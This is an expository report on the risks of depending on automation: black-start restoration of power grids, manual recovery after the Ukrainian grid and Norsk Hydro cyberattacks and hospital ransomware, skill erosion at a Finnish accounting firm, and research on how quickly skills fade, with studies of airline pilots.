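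Several participants expected gas to keep flowing early in a blackout, but NERC found no analysis showing that it generally would. It may in some places, since one pipeline company told NERC that 97% of its main compressor stations run on gas and have backup power. Most plants had not checked whether their oil suppliers could deliver in a blackout, and they usually contacted those suppliers by email or landline, which a blackout could easily cut off.

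Most owners of dual-fuel units tested them on the main fuel, and only a few had tried starting them on the backup. At least one unit has to start on gas before it can switch to oil, so its oil can't be used for a black start when gas is unavailable.

Most plants trained staff in black start once a year. They usually taught cold-weather work separately, and NERC saw no sign that simulator exercises combined the two. One participant argued that combining them was unnecessary, because the winter plan would already be protecting the plant when the blackout came. The Texas study found a more basic skills problem. In a restart, at least one generator in each island must hold the frequency steady by itself, which generators rarely have to do on a large grid. A transmission company reported trouble with plants unfamiliar with this way of running, and said nobody had a verified list of the generators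 that could do it.

NERC made nine recommendations. Planners should consider cold-weather performance when they choose black-start units, and perhaps recheck the units every year. Restart procedures should include steps for extreme cold, and owners should identify the parts that cold could disable, including those used only in a restart. Planners should also set firmer minimum fuel stocks, and owners of dual-fuel plants should tell planners about any remaining risk to either fuel supply. Electricity and gas companies should write joint restoration plans. Those responsible for obtaining pollution waivers should make sure they can do so during a blackout. NERC also recommended regular test starts on backup fuel and simulator training that covers extreme cold.

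These measures are sensible, but companies do not have to adopt them. Test starts on the second fuel seem the most worthwhile, because they would expose a fault that ordinary tests cannot find.

### Replacing the old plants

Many black-start plants are old, and owners are closing them for reasons unrelated to restarting the grid. In Great Britain, black start depended on large power stations, mostly coal and gas. *Black Start from Non-Traditional Generation Technologies* (2019), a study for the grid operator National Grid ESO, forecast that all the coal plants would stop generating by 2024. Gas plants were running less often, which made it more expensive to keep them warm and ready.

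The study considered wind farms, solar farms, batteries and small local generators as replacements. Most could not start without outside power. Most also used inverters, the electronics that turn direct current into alternating current, that could only follow a voltage wave already present on the grid. A restart needs grid-forming inverters, which create the wave themselves. The study described upgrading as straightforward if somebody paid for it. Batteries would also be no use if they happened to be empty when the grid failed. According to the study, no place in the world was known to have proved it could coordinate a distributed restart, in which many small plants build up local islands and then join them.

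Batteries have since become much more common, but operators have been slow to rely on them for restarts. A Californian utility demonstrated a battery black start in 2017, yet ERCOT's restoration plan included no batteries at the time of the 2023 study. AEMO's *System Restart Technical Advice* (2025) reports that no inverter-based plant had offered restart services in Australia's main market, partly for lack of practical experience with them. AEMO was considering trials. Operators want experience before they sign a contract, but owners have little reason to fit the equipment until they have one.

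Links to other grids have the best record of restarting a grid after a blackout, and they restored power to South Australia and much of Spain. American companies told NERC that their restoration plans generally leave out imported power, although several would consider using it in an actual blackout. New York City may come to depend on it more. The state's power authority plans to retire small gas plants there, some of which can provide black start, and expects other resources to replace them, including a new transmission line from Quebec. NERC thinks the line would help diversify the city's plan, but notes that a widespread cold snap could leave Quebec short of power too.

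Australia's existing black-start plants may close before it has replacements. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) warns that without timely action it may be unable to meet the current restart standard in some regions. Rooftop solar adds to the problem because operators need steady blocks of 5 to 10 MW of demand early in a restart, and they may not find them on a sunny day. A new gas turbine could provide black start if its owner fitted the equipment during construction. Owners have had little incentive to do this, so AEMO wants the rules to encourage it.

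## Working by hand after cyberattacks: Ukraine's grid, Norsk Hydro and hospitals

A cyberattack can disable an organization's computers without damaging its machinery. Staff then have working equipment, but not the software they normally use to control it or to know what to do with it. This happened to three Ukrainian electricity companies in 2015, to the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro in 2019, and to several hospital systems since. All of them kept working to some extent, and how well depended on what they had kept from before automation.

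### Ukraine's grid

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control screens of three regional distribution companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers also erased software the companies needed for recovery and disabled the devices that carry commands from the control room to the substations. The companies therefore could not have closed the breakers remotely just by repairing the control room's computers, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a report by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information.

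Crews drove to the substations, switched them to manual control and closed the breakers by hand. One company, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations at about 3:35 pm and had reconnected all its customers by 6:56 pm. The three companies took three to six hours to restore power to everyone, according to SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*.

The crews could work by hand because the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls, E&E News reported in July 2016. An American homeland security official credited the people who "got in trucks and knew where to go". But dispatchers could not see the state of the network, and thousands of fake calls to one company's call centre kept customers from reporting outages.

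The job was also much easier than a black start. The attack hit local distribution, so the national grid was still live, and closing a breaker was generally enough to reconnect the customers behind it. Sobczak and Behr (2016) point out in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* that the affected areas were used to power cuts. Crews there had probably restored supplies by hand fairly recently, although the published accounts don't describe their experience.

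Manual operation continued long after power was restored. Two months later, all three companies were still running with restrictions, according to the US government's account, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which draws on interviews with the companies' staff. Sobczak and Behr report that the worst-hit companies spent months in manual mode because they could not trust their networks.

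Running substations by hand takes a lot of people. Staffing one substation around the clock means covering 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs. Thirty substations would need about 126 people, before allowing for holidays and illness. The Ukrainian companies may have managed with far fewer, since not every substation needs someone all the time.

In December 2016, attackers cut power at a transmission substation in Kyiv. The operator switched to manual control and began restoring power within 30 minutes, according to Slowik (2018).

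American engineers wondered whether their own utilities could also restore power by hand. SANS warned in January 2016 that utilities more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems this way. This was an expert judgement, since no such utility had been through an attack of this kind. In their joint report, SANS and E-ISAC said that automation had made the Ukrainian companies attractive targets. The companies had automated enough for an intruder to open breakers at many substations remotely, but they had kept their older controls and so could still recover by hand.

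### Norsk Hydro

Norsk Hydro employs about 35,000 people in 40 countries. Early on 19 March 2019, ransomware, which encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment to unlock them, began spreading through its computers. The company disconnected its whole network to contain the damage. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, Hydro's head of communications, Halvor Molland, said that most of the group then had to work for six to eight weeks more or less as if it had thrown its computers away.

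Most of the factories could keep running at first because their production equipment was not directly connected to the company's main computer platform. The hydropower stations were even better protected because Norwegian law requires their systems to be separate. The table shows output by division two and nine days after the attack, taken from Norsk Hydro's statement of 21 March and its *Update on cyber attack March 28* (2019).

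| Division | 21 March | 28 March |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Normal | Normal |
| Bauxite and alumina | Normal | Normal |
| Primary metal | Normal, with more manual work | Normal, with more manual work |
| Rolled products | Mostly normal | Normal, with more manual work |
| Extruded products | About 50% | 80–85% in three units, 40–50% in the fourth |

The fourth extrusion unit, Building Systems, was almost at a standstill on 26 March, according to Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 26* (2019). Process Engineering's *Hydro says business on course after cyber-attack* (2019) put the extrusion division at around 85% of normal output on 23 April, five weeks after the attack. Most of the division had already been close to that level in March, so workarounds seem to have recovered most of the lost output quickly and then reached a limit.

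Extrusion probably suffered most because it depends so heavily on customer information. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, but an extrusion plant makes parts for particular customers by pushing heated aluminium through a shaped steel plate called a die. The division had more than 30,000 customers, and the company had more than 50,000 dies. Workers used software to track orders and find the right die for each one. Without it, they didn't know what to make, even though the machines still worked.

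BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* describes how Norsk Hydro's largest aluminium plant, in Cressona, Pennsylvania, kept working after the attack. Managers got a call telling them to print as much as they could before the servers went off. Afterwards, staff phoned customers and asked them to resend their orders by text message or to personal email accounts. They printed each order on old computers from a storeroom, and salespeople, who had no other work to do, put on safety gear and carried the sheets to the factory floor. The manager paid suppliers by fax, so those who still had fax machines got their money first.

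A plant in Lichtervelde, Belgium, ran more or less as normal, according to the Ocean Industry Authority. Its sales manager distrusted the computer system and printed all the orders for a ring binder every Monday morning, so the printouts were a few hours old when the attack came on a Tuesday. Staff in Hamburg had a printed list of 16,000 spare parts as part of their emergency plan, and the technical department in Britain drew plans with pencils and rulers, according to Norsk Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack*. Elsewhere, people searched wastepaper baskets for old printouts with customer details.

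Rough information was good enough for some jobs. Payday for 5,000 employees in Brazil was two days away, so Norsk Hydro's chief information officer reused the previous month's payments, leaving out people who had since left. He estimated the payments were about 90% accurate. Underpaid workers could be paid the difference later. The same error rate in production would have been much more expensive, because wrongly shaped window frames have to be scrapped.

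Retired employees also came back to help, though accounts differ on what they did. Molland told the Ocean Industry Authority that some machines were so automated that nobody in the workforce had ever run them by hand, and that pensioners offered the missing expertise. BBC's *How a ransomware attack cost one firm £45m* also says that long-retired workers helped run production lines the old way, but that in many cases the lines stopped. Briggs (2019), in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, writes that the retirees knew the old paper system. BloombergQuint describes a smaller role at one Norwegian plant, Magnor, where they helped print and sort orders.

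These accounts could all be true of different plants. None of them gives the number of people who came back or the amount of output they saved, and Molland himself would not go as far as the headlines about pensioners rescuing the company. His remark about the machines is still the most worrying part of the story, because it describes never-skilling. The company could fill the gap only because people who had done the work were still alive, lived nearby and were willing to help. In another ten or fifteen years, many of them would have been too old.

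Equipment was also a problem. Molland thought some factories had gone too far with automation and removed "a few too many buttons", and that it made sense to put some manual controls back.

Norsk Hydro put the cost of the first full week at NOK 300–350 million. Its *Fourth quarter 2019* (2020) estimates the year's total at NOK 650–750 million and recognizes NOK 187 million in insurance compensation for the last quarter. Norsk Hydro's *Cyber-attack on Hydro* gives a final figure of around NOK 800 million, roughly $90 million at the time. If the first-week estimate was about right, some 40% of the loss came before the workarounds were running well, and a paper order book would have been most valuable in that week.

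### Hospitals on paper

Hospitals need even more information than an extrusion plant, and a mistake can injure a patient. The University of Vermont Medical Center in Burlington lost access to its electronic records in October 2020 and worked without them for nearly a month. Hospitals generally keep paper forms and procedures for computer outages, but they plan mainly for outages that last hours or a few days. Many of the younger doctors and nurses in Burlington had never used paper charts and needed help from older colleagues.

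Paper forms could record new information, but they could not replace the patient histories in the system. The cancer centre had to turn away many chemotherapy patients because staff could not see their treatment plans, and clinicians rebuilt some of the plans partly from memory. Chemotherapy doses depend on what a patient has already received, so even an experienced nurse needed the patient's treatment history.

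Ireland's public health service shut down all its computer systems nationwide after a ransomware attack on 14 May 2021. Staff went back to pen and paper, hospitals cancelled many outpatient appointments, and laboratories asked doctors to send only urgent tests. Some radiotherapy patients moved to private hospitals because radiotherapy machines cannot safely treat patients without their electronic treatment plans. The health service took about four months to restore nearly all its software.

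The best evidence on harm comes from data on many American hospitals. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), the University of Minnesota health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay studied older patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme. They found that hospitals treated 17–25% fewer patients in the first week of an attack. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from about three in 100 to about four.

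That large increase can't be attributed to paper charts alone, because an attack can also delay scans and laboratory results. The study can't show how many deaths each problem caused, and better practice with paper might have prevented only some of them.

### A law to study old controls

The Ukrainian crews' success interested the US Congress. In 2016, senators proposed the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, which would pay national laboratories to test whether "analog and nondigital" controls could protect the grid from remote attack. The idea was that a remote intruder cannot turn a switch that only moves by hand. E&E News put the cost of that early version of the bill at $11.5 million.

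Three grid security specialists, Michael Assante, Tim Roxey and Andy Bochman, had already argued in 2015 for simpler controls on the most important equipment. They said every major piece of grid equipment now depended on hundreds of digital devices, with software and parts from many suppliers. One of them remembered a utility worker called Fred, who slept at the substation and changed the settings when told to. They suggested that utilities might need to hire workers like him again, or install backup controls that nobody could reach or reprogram from outside.

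Having staff operate equipment by hand and installing analogue devices are different measures, although the debate often treated them as one. An analogue protective relay detects a fault and trips a breaker automatically, without software. It is fast and needs nobody on duty, but someone has to visit it to change a setting. Manual control needs a trained person every time. It is too slow for a fault that develops in seconds, as the voltage rise in Spain did, but it can work well for reconnecting customers afterwards.

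Congress passed the act in December 2019 as part of the annual defence bill. It created a two-year pilot programme in the national laboratories and a working group to evaluate the results and help develop a national strategy for "cyber-informed engineering", according to the Department of Energy's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 (NDAA)*. *Senate Report 116-71* shows that a committee had limited the pilot to owners of infrastructure covered by a 2013 executive order because an attack on it could be catastrophic. The law did not require utilities to install or keep manual controls.

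The department's strategy, published in 2022, encourages engineers to consider cyberattacks from the start of a design and to limit the physical damage an intruder could do. This can include planning for manual operation. The strategy is broader than the original idea, and probably more useful for designing a new substation than for deciding whether to remove an old switch. It is unclear whether the pilot led any utility to put manual controls back.

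### Whether to keep manual controls

The main objection to manual operation is that it needs too many people. Marty Edwards, who then ran the US government's response team for attacks on industrial control systems, told E&E News that working by hand was easier for a company serving one small region than for one spread over several states.

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a crew needs 40 minutes to drive to a substation and restore it. Six crews could restore 30 substations in three hours and 20 minutes, about as long as Kyivoblenergo took. Now suppose a larger American utility with 30 crews loses 600 substations, and longer drives raise the time per substation to an hour and a half. The work would take 30 hours, even without breaks for sleep. The utility would need about 270 crews to match the Ukrainian time.

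Manual work also causes errors. SANS praised the Ukrainians for running their network without an automated control centre, but cautioned that doing so adds risk. A crew that cannot see the rest of the network might overload a line or energize one that colleagues are repairing. Britain's air traffic company expected more typing errors if it replaced its flight-plan computer with typists.

Cris Thomas, a strategist at the security company Tenable, called it "a step backward" to pursue manual operation at the expense of cyberdefence, and said that companies should patch their systems and write more secure software. That is a good argument against replacing automation but a weaker one against keeping working hand controls alongside it, since they don't stop anyone from patching software. Patches also cannot stop every intruder, and most of the Ukrainian attack used legitimate passwords and the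 companies' own remote-control tools. Thomas also thought a similar attack on the United States unlikely, and a utility that agrees may reasonably spend less on a fallback.

Supporters of manual operation can also be overconfident. Tom Fanning, then chief executive of the American utility Southern Company, said that the electricity industry could run manually because "we used to do it". Norsk Hydro had also once run its machines manually, but by 2019 some of its plants employed nobody who knew how. A utility that wants to rely on hand controls has to pay people to practise using them, and must be able to find enough of those people in an emergency.

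How much to spend on preparing to work by hand depends on the likely loss. If an attack like Norsk Hydro's came once every 20 years, and better preparation would have avoided a quarter of the NOK 800 million loss, the company could justify spending about NOK 10 million a year. That is just under NOK 60,000 a year for each of its 170 sites, which would easily pay for printing the order book every week and some practice on the machines, but probably not for refitting manual controls everywhere. Keeping existing controls is usually much cheaper than reinstalling them, so the best time to make this calculation is before removing them.

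## An accounting firm that switched off its software

In 2015, a Finnish accounting firm switched off one of its own programs. Unlike the victims of the attacks in Ukraine and at Norsk Hydro, it had time to prepare, but its accountants still couldn't do the work without the program. The firm has nearly 1,000 employees and keeps the books of other companies, including large energy producers. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the case without naming the firm.

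The researchers came across the loss of skills while studying automation in general. In November 2016 they interviewed 13 of the firm's accountants and managers, and three experienced accountants said they were struggling with a task that a program used to do. The researchers followed this up until September 2020. In all, they held 25 interviews with 16 people, two of whom worked at the company that sold the program and one at the national association of accounting firms. They avoided the term "skill erosion" unless an interviewee used it first.

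The study is valuable because firms rarely let outsiders examine a failure like this. But its evidence is mostly what people remembered. Only four of the interviewees had lost skills themselves, and nobody tested what the accountants could do before, during or after the years they used the program.

### The task and the program

Fixed assets are things such as buildings, machines and vehicles. A company spreads the cost of each one over several years, which accountants call depreciation. In Finland, depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from depreciation in its tax return, and the accountant has to track the difference. Suppose a company buys a machine for €100,000. It writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts but deducts 25% of the remaining value each year in its tax return. The total difference is €15,000 after one year and €23,750 after two. A large client has many assets, and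 an error that has built up for several years is hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn mainly by doing the work, and they are legally responsible for the result.

The firm bought a specialized program in 2008. Accountants entered the price of each asset and a depreciation method, and the program calculated the rest. It produced a report that matched the tax office's own form and drafted answers to questions the office was likely to ask. It followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. The firm appointed one accountant as "key user" to attend outside training and teach the others.

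In 2015, senior managers replaced this program and the main accounting system with a single platform for everybody, which they expected to make the firm more efficient. The new platform had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets. The lead researcher explained in iTnews' *AI and skillsets* that managers had assumed the accountants should be able to work without the program.

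### How the errors came to light

The old program had recorded the depreciation differences automatically, and some of the accountants had never known that this step existed, so they couldn't ask for it in the new platform. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, an earlier account of the case (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), quotes an accountant who remembered talk of leaving out some "luxury feature", which turned out to be this function. Nobody recorded the differences for two years. The key user, who disliked the decision to drop the program, left soon after the switch and took much of the remaining expertise with them.

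It isn't clear who first noticed the problem. According to the 2018 paper, the accountants saw that figures in the balance sheet did not match. According to the 2023 paper, clients and the tax agency began asking about mismatches some months after the switch. Rinta-Kahila, in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*, writes that the firm learned of the problem only after a client found errors. This matters a little because accountants who could spot a wrong balance sheet had kept at least some of their skill.

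Either way, they could not correct it. The firm had to hire consultants from the company whose program it had just dropped. The consultants traced the missing amounts and produced correct tax reports. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions. A client had already asked how it could trust the firm's figures.

### Relearning the work

The accountants studied tax law and the old program's manual. They could still open old client files in an offline version of the program, so they copied its reports into spreadsheets and worked backwards to see how each number had been calculated. This was enough for fairly simple cases. For harder ones, they asked colleagues in other departments or paid the consultants. They also wrote manuals so that the next person would not have to start again.

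The firm ran workshops on example cases and made Chamber of Commerce courses compulsory for its accountants. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving. Neither paper gives a figure for the cost, but the change took up staff time. One accountant, who had mostly done ordinary bookkeeping with some fixed-asset work, now spent most of her hours on fixed assets.

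This recovery was easier because the old files still opened, the vendor was still in business and willing to help, and two of the managers had done fixed-asset accounting themselves. If the vendor had gone bankrupt, the firm could have lost the program and the consultants at the same time.

One of the two main fixed-asset accountants had never done the work before the firm bought the program, so she was learning it for the first time rather than relearning it. The 2023 paper uses "skill erosion" for her case too, though it was one of never-skilling.

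### The four loops

The researchers explain the case with a diagram from system dynamics, a method for showing how causes feed back on one another. The diagram has two balancing loops, which counteract a change as a thermostat does, and two reinforcing loops, which amplify it. All four loops begin with a burdensome task.

In the *mindfulness loop*, a balancing loop, a hard task makes people pay attention, attention builds skill, and skill makes the task easier. The researchers use "attention" to mean knowing what each step does, keeping up with the law and checking the finished report. The task gets easier slowly, because people need time to learn.

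The *reliance loop* is also balancing, but much faster. When people hand the task to a program, their burden drops at once. The researchers compare this to drinking coffee when tired. Coffee works sooner than better sleep or exercise, so people are tempted to depend on it.

The *individual skill-erosion loop* is a side effect of relying on software. When a program is always right, people become complacent and stop paying attention. Their skill fades, so the task becomes harder to do by hand and they depend on the program even more.

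Managers drive the *organizational skill-erosion loop*. Automation frees up staff time, so the firm performs better and managers see no harm in it. They become complacent too and stop enforcing the measures meant to maintain skills. At this firm, outside training was compulsory only for the key user, and nobody assessed the other accountants' fixed-asset skills. Workers then pay even less attention, with the same effects as in the individual loop.

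The interviews support the first half of each of these two vicious circles better than the second half, in which fading skill makes people rely on the program more. The accountants already relied on it almost completely, and they could not feel the task getting harder while they weren't doing it. The researchers accept that the difficulty becomes apparent only when somebody needs to understand the task again, as happened in 2015, when the accountants pleaded for the automation to come back. Until then, the evidence fits a simpler explanation just as well, that the accountants paid less attention because the program was reliable and lost skill as a result. A true vicious circle would speed up over time, but nobody measured the rate of change.

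### Why nobody noticed

The accountants and managers judged the arrangement by its reports, which were correct. Neither the tax office nor the auditors complained. The vendor updated the program when the law changed, so one accountant often stopped listening during internal training because, in her view, the content had already been "thought out behind the software". When the tax office sent a question, another accountant copied the program's suggested answer into the reply.

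Users could also press a key to see how the program had handled an item, but they rarely did. The researchers think this feature could have helped people maintain their understanding, but that knowing an explanation was available also reassured them, so they relied on the program more.

Managers had even less information. The head of the unit, who knew fixed-asset accounting well, found out about the problem only after the switch. When she asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the program's report. Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, told Athow (2025) that the program was in a way "too perfect" (*Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating*).

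This was a dormant failure, much like the one at the Quarantine power station in South Australia, and the firm could have found it with a test. For example, each accountant could have prepared one client's report by hand every year. Even running the spreadsheets alongside the old program for one year-end would probably have exposed the missing step while the program could still supply the right answer.

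Managers elsewhere may be more alert to the loss of skills. The consultancy BCG surveyed 70 senior executives about AI, and half said they were already seeing de-skilling in their organizations. These are the executives' impressions, not test results, and BCG has some interest in finding a problem it can advise on.

### How to weaken the loops

Both harmful loops work by reducing attention, so the researchers think managing attention is the most effective way to intervene. Rinta-Kahila advises workers to counter the individual loop by following what the system is doing, keeping their knowledge current and checking results even when they look fine. This advice is sensible, but the accountants had little reason to do any of these things while the program was right every time.

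The organizational loop therefore seems the better target. Managers can require training and assess skills in performance reviews. Professional bodies and regulators can also put pressure on managers, as they do in hospitals. Penttinen and his colleague Joona Ruissalo suggested further measures to Athow, including workshops on unusual cases, practice with the automation off, audits in which staff have to justify an output, and software that regularly prompts users to do so.

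The researchers want managers to balance the reliance loop with enough attention to keep people competent, rather than break it, because firms would lose too much by giving up automation. The firm later tried to automate some of the repetitive fixed-asset work again, while spreading the expertise across the team so that it no longer depended on one person. There is little evidence yet for any of these measures, and the 2023 paper leaves testing them to future research.

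### How much one firm can show

The firm had other problems besides lost skill. Fixed-asset work by spreadsheet is slow even for experts, which is why the firm bought the program, so some of the struggle after 2015 came from the extra work. The firm also lost its best-informed accountant at a bad time. Managers switched the program off without a full list of what it did, which would have caused trouble for a skilled team too. Still, a skilled team would probably have noticed within one year-end that a step was missing.

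The researchers checked their model with four people at two other accounting firms, who found it convincing. This is weak support, because the four had read a summary of the model beforehand and could have found it plausible without having seen what it describes happen.

Other studies have found similar patterns. Axelsen (2012), in *Continued use of intelligent decision aids and auditor knowledge*, found that auditors who had used decision software for longer, or depended on it more, tended to know less about their work. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, spent a year with 42 cancer-treatment staff and administrators whose hospital system had introduced AI for planning radiation doses. Planning became 15% faster, but after a few months some participants reported that their intuition was "rusting". Unlike the Finnish accountants, they noticed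 this while the system was still running, so the loss is not always hidden. This study also relies largely on what people said about their own skills.

The 2018 paper also cites contrary evidence. In one study, company-wide planning software did not deskill employees. In another, workers made up for knowing less about the task by knowing more about the system. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the field evidence of deskilling from AI as thin and contested.

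The case may also be a poor guide to AI because the program followed fixed rules, which the accountants could work out from old reports and rebuild in a spreadsheet. Staff who lost access to a large language model would still have its past answers, but they could not work out its method from them in the same way. However, AI systems make more mistakes than this program did, and people who have to correct mistakes every week may stay in practice, as Bainbridge's operators did when alarms went off all day.

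The loss was also fairly mild. Going by the dates in the 2023 paper, the firm had seven years of easier work and then about two difficult ones, and the accounting manager still thinks the program was highly beneficial. A firm could reasonably choose to let its staff lose this skill, provided it kept the program or had someone to call. This firm never made that choice, and it removed the program as if its staff still had the skill.

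### "AI debris"

Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, extends the point to AI systems that organizations withdraw. "AI debris" is what remains in an organization after the system is gone, such as corrupted records, damaged trust and unrepaired harm. One of its six types, "capability debris", is the loss of human judgement and expertise. Frimpong argues that organizations expect judgement and expertise to return on their own once the system is removed, and that they may not.

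Frimpong's paper adds a concept but no new evidence. Its claim about what happens after a system is removed rests on the 2018 accounting study, and neither of its own two cases documents a loss of skill. The first is a recruiting tool that Amazon dropped because it was biased against women. Frimpong acknowledges that no independent account shows how the tool affected recruiters' judgement. In the second, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The thorough public record of that case covers debt, broken families and lost trust, rather than any loss of skill among officials.

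The paper is more useful as a checklist. Its test for capability debris is whether staff could do the old task competently today without the system, and it suggests looking at their error rates when they work by hand. It distinguishes this from "procedural debris", in which the workflow is still designed as if the system were supplying its outputs. The accounting firm had both problems, since its accountants lacked the skill and its process was missing a step that the program used to perform. Retraining the accountants would not have restored that step unless somebody had also noticed it was missing.

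Frimpong doubts that many organizations would adopt the checklist voluntarily, because they would have to document their own failings. Regulators or large customers would probably have to require it and protect those who answered honestly. Another weakness is that the checklist begins with a signed decision to withdraw the system and assesses staff skills several steps later. The accounting firm needed that assessment before its managers decided.

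## How fast unused skills fade: airline pilots and sewing-machine operators

The Finnish accountants lost a skill, but nobody tested them along the way, so we can't tell from their case how quickly they lost it. For more than a century, psychologists have measured how fast skills fade, at first by testing themselves. An experimenter named Swift learned to type over 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained over 11 days. People in these early experiments performed worse after a break, but they relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it.

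Later researchers tested larger groups, including airline pilots and factory workers. Their results give rough rates of skill decay and suggest that some of the skills in a job fade much sooner than others, so a person can feel competent because of the skills that remain.

### Measurements across many skills

The best-known summary is a meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues (1998), which statistically pooled results from 53 earlier articles. They expressed each loss as an effect size, the change in average performance divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). A loss of 1 takes an average performer down to about the 16th percentile of the scores at the end of training. The table shows their results as reprinted in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023).

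| Time without practice | Number of results | Average loss (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | None |
| 1–7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | 1.27 |

The smaller loss at one to three months must come from differences between the studies, such as their tasks and tests, because people don't regain a skill by waiting. Half the results come from breaks of a week or less and only three from breaks of more than a year, but people may go much longer without using a manual fallback.

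The average loss was larger on tests of accuracy (1.02) than on tests of speed (0.33). *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that mental skills also faded faster than physical ones. Arthur and colleagues had expected accuracy to suffer more, because learners often reach their best accuracy early in training and wrongly think they have mastered the task. Tatel warns that speed and accuracy are hard to compare, since people can often stay accurate by slowing down.

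When Tatel repeated the analysis for physical skills alone, leaving out tasks such as memorizing nonsense syllables, accuracy fell by only about 0.13 standard deviations after a break of a week or less. The published version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), draws on 457 reports. It found that the average loss grew by about 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy and 0.06 for speed. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after about 13 months. If the skills needed to restart a grid fade at a similar rate, three years between joint exercises is too long.

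These averages are a poor guide to any one skill. In Tatel's data, the length of the break explained only about 14% of the variation in accuracy results and 5% in speed results. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of workplace-relevant training only, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear link with time. Employers therefore have to test a particular skill to find out how long it will last.

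Occasional use seems to help. In Tatel's analysis, accuracy declined more slowly, by about 0.06 standard deviations a month, when people had some chance to perform the skill during the break.

### What airline pilots keep and lose

Pilots are a useful test case because flying takes both physical and mental skills. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments and then kept them from flying for four months. The pilots could still scan the instruments and work the controls well, but their memory for procedures and their sense of the aircraft's position had deteriorated significantly.

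Airline pilots, by contrast, keep flying while the automation does much of the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator. Over about five hours, the researchers switched off different parts of the automation and scored the pilots' performance. A pilot working for the researchers sat in the other seat and did what he was asked but never volunteered help.

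The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. All 16 flew an arrival without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. Each had three courses to follow, and one pilot strayed from one of them. They missed 10% of assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet, compared with 2% on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all these aids off.

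Pilots sometimes made more errors with partial automation than without it. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed 38% of assigned speeds while steering by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but 6% without these aids. Speed errors during arrivals also made the researchers suspect that pilots did not fully understand the automatic throttle when it ran without the autopilot.

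Navigation was much weaker. The researchers took away the computer that follows the route and had the pilots use radio beacons, as they had learned to do in training. Nearly all could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but only one got through the whole sequence without a significant error. Four pilots read a descent from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to make it. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach. The pilots remembered how to operate the equipment but had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

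The pilots also had difficulty diagnosing faults. The researchers secretly disabled the warning system and made one altimeter lag. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but five never checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. In another test, a simulated blockage made every airspeed reading false. Fifteen pilots slowed until they set off the stall warning, which signals that the wings are close to losing lift. Half of them set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

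Casner and colleagues think attention explains some of this. Every two minutes or so, they asked pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots were thinking about something else 20% of the time when the navigation computer was on and 5% when it was off. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. This fits Bainbridge's account and that of the Finnish researchers, but with only 16 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Inattentive pilots may also have been worse navigators all along.

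The study also has no earlier scores, so the researchers could not measure how much each pilot had forgotten. Forgetting is still a likely explanation, because all 16 pilots said they had trained thoroughly with radio beacons.

### Recent practice and precise flying

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) found a clearer problem with hand control. The study used 126 randomly selected airline pilots in four groups, made up of short-haul and long-haul captains and first officers. Each pilot flew a simulated landing approach by hand, using basic instruments to follow a radio beam to the runway. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and spend most of each one on autopilot, strayed further from the beam than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying hours or the time since flight school.

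Casner and colleagues therefore described hand skills as reasonably well kept, while Haslbeck and Hoermann described them as eroding. Much of the disagreement comes from how they scored the flying. Casner's team counted only large errors, such as being more than 10 knots off the assigned speed. Haslbeck and Hoermann averaged each pilot's deviation from the beam, which detects a loss of precision long before it becomes dangerous, so a pilot could easily pass Casner's test and still score poorly on theirs.

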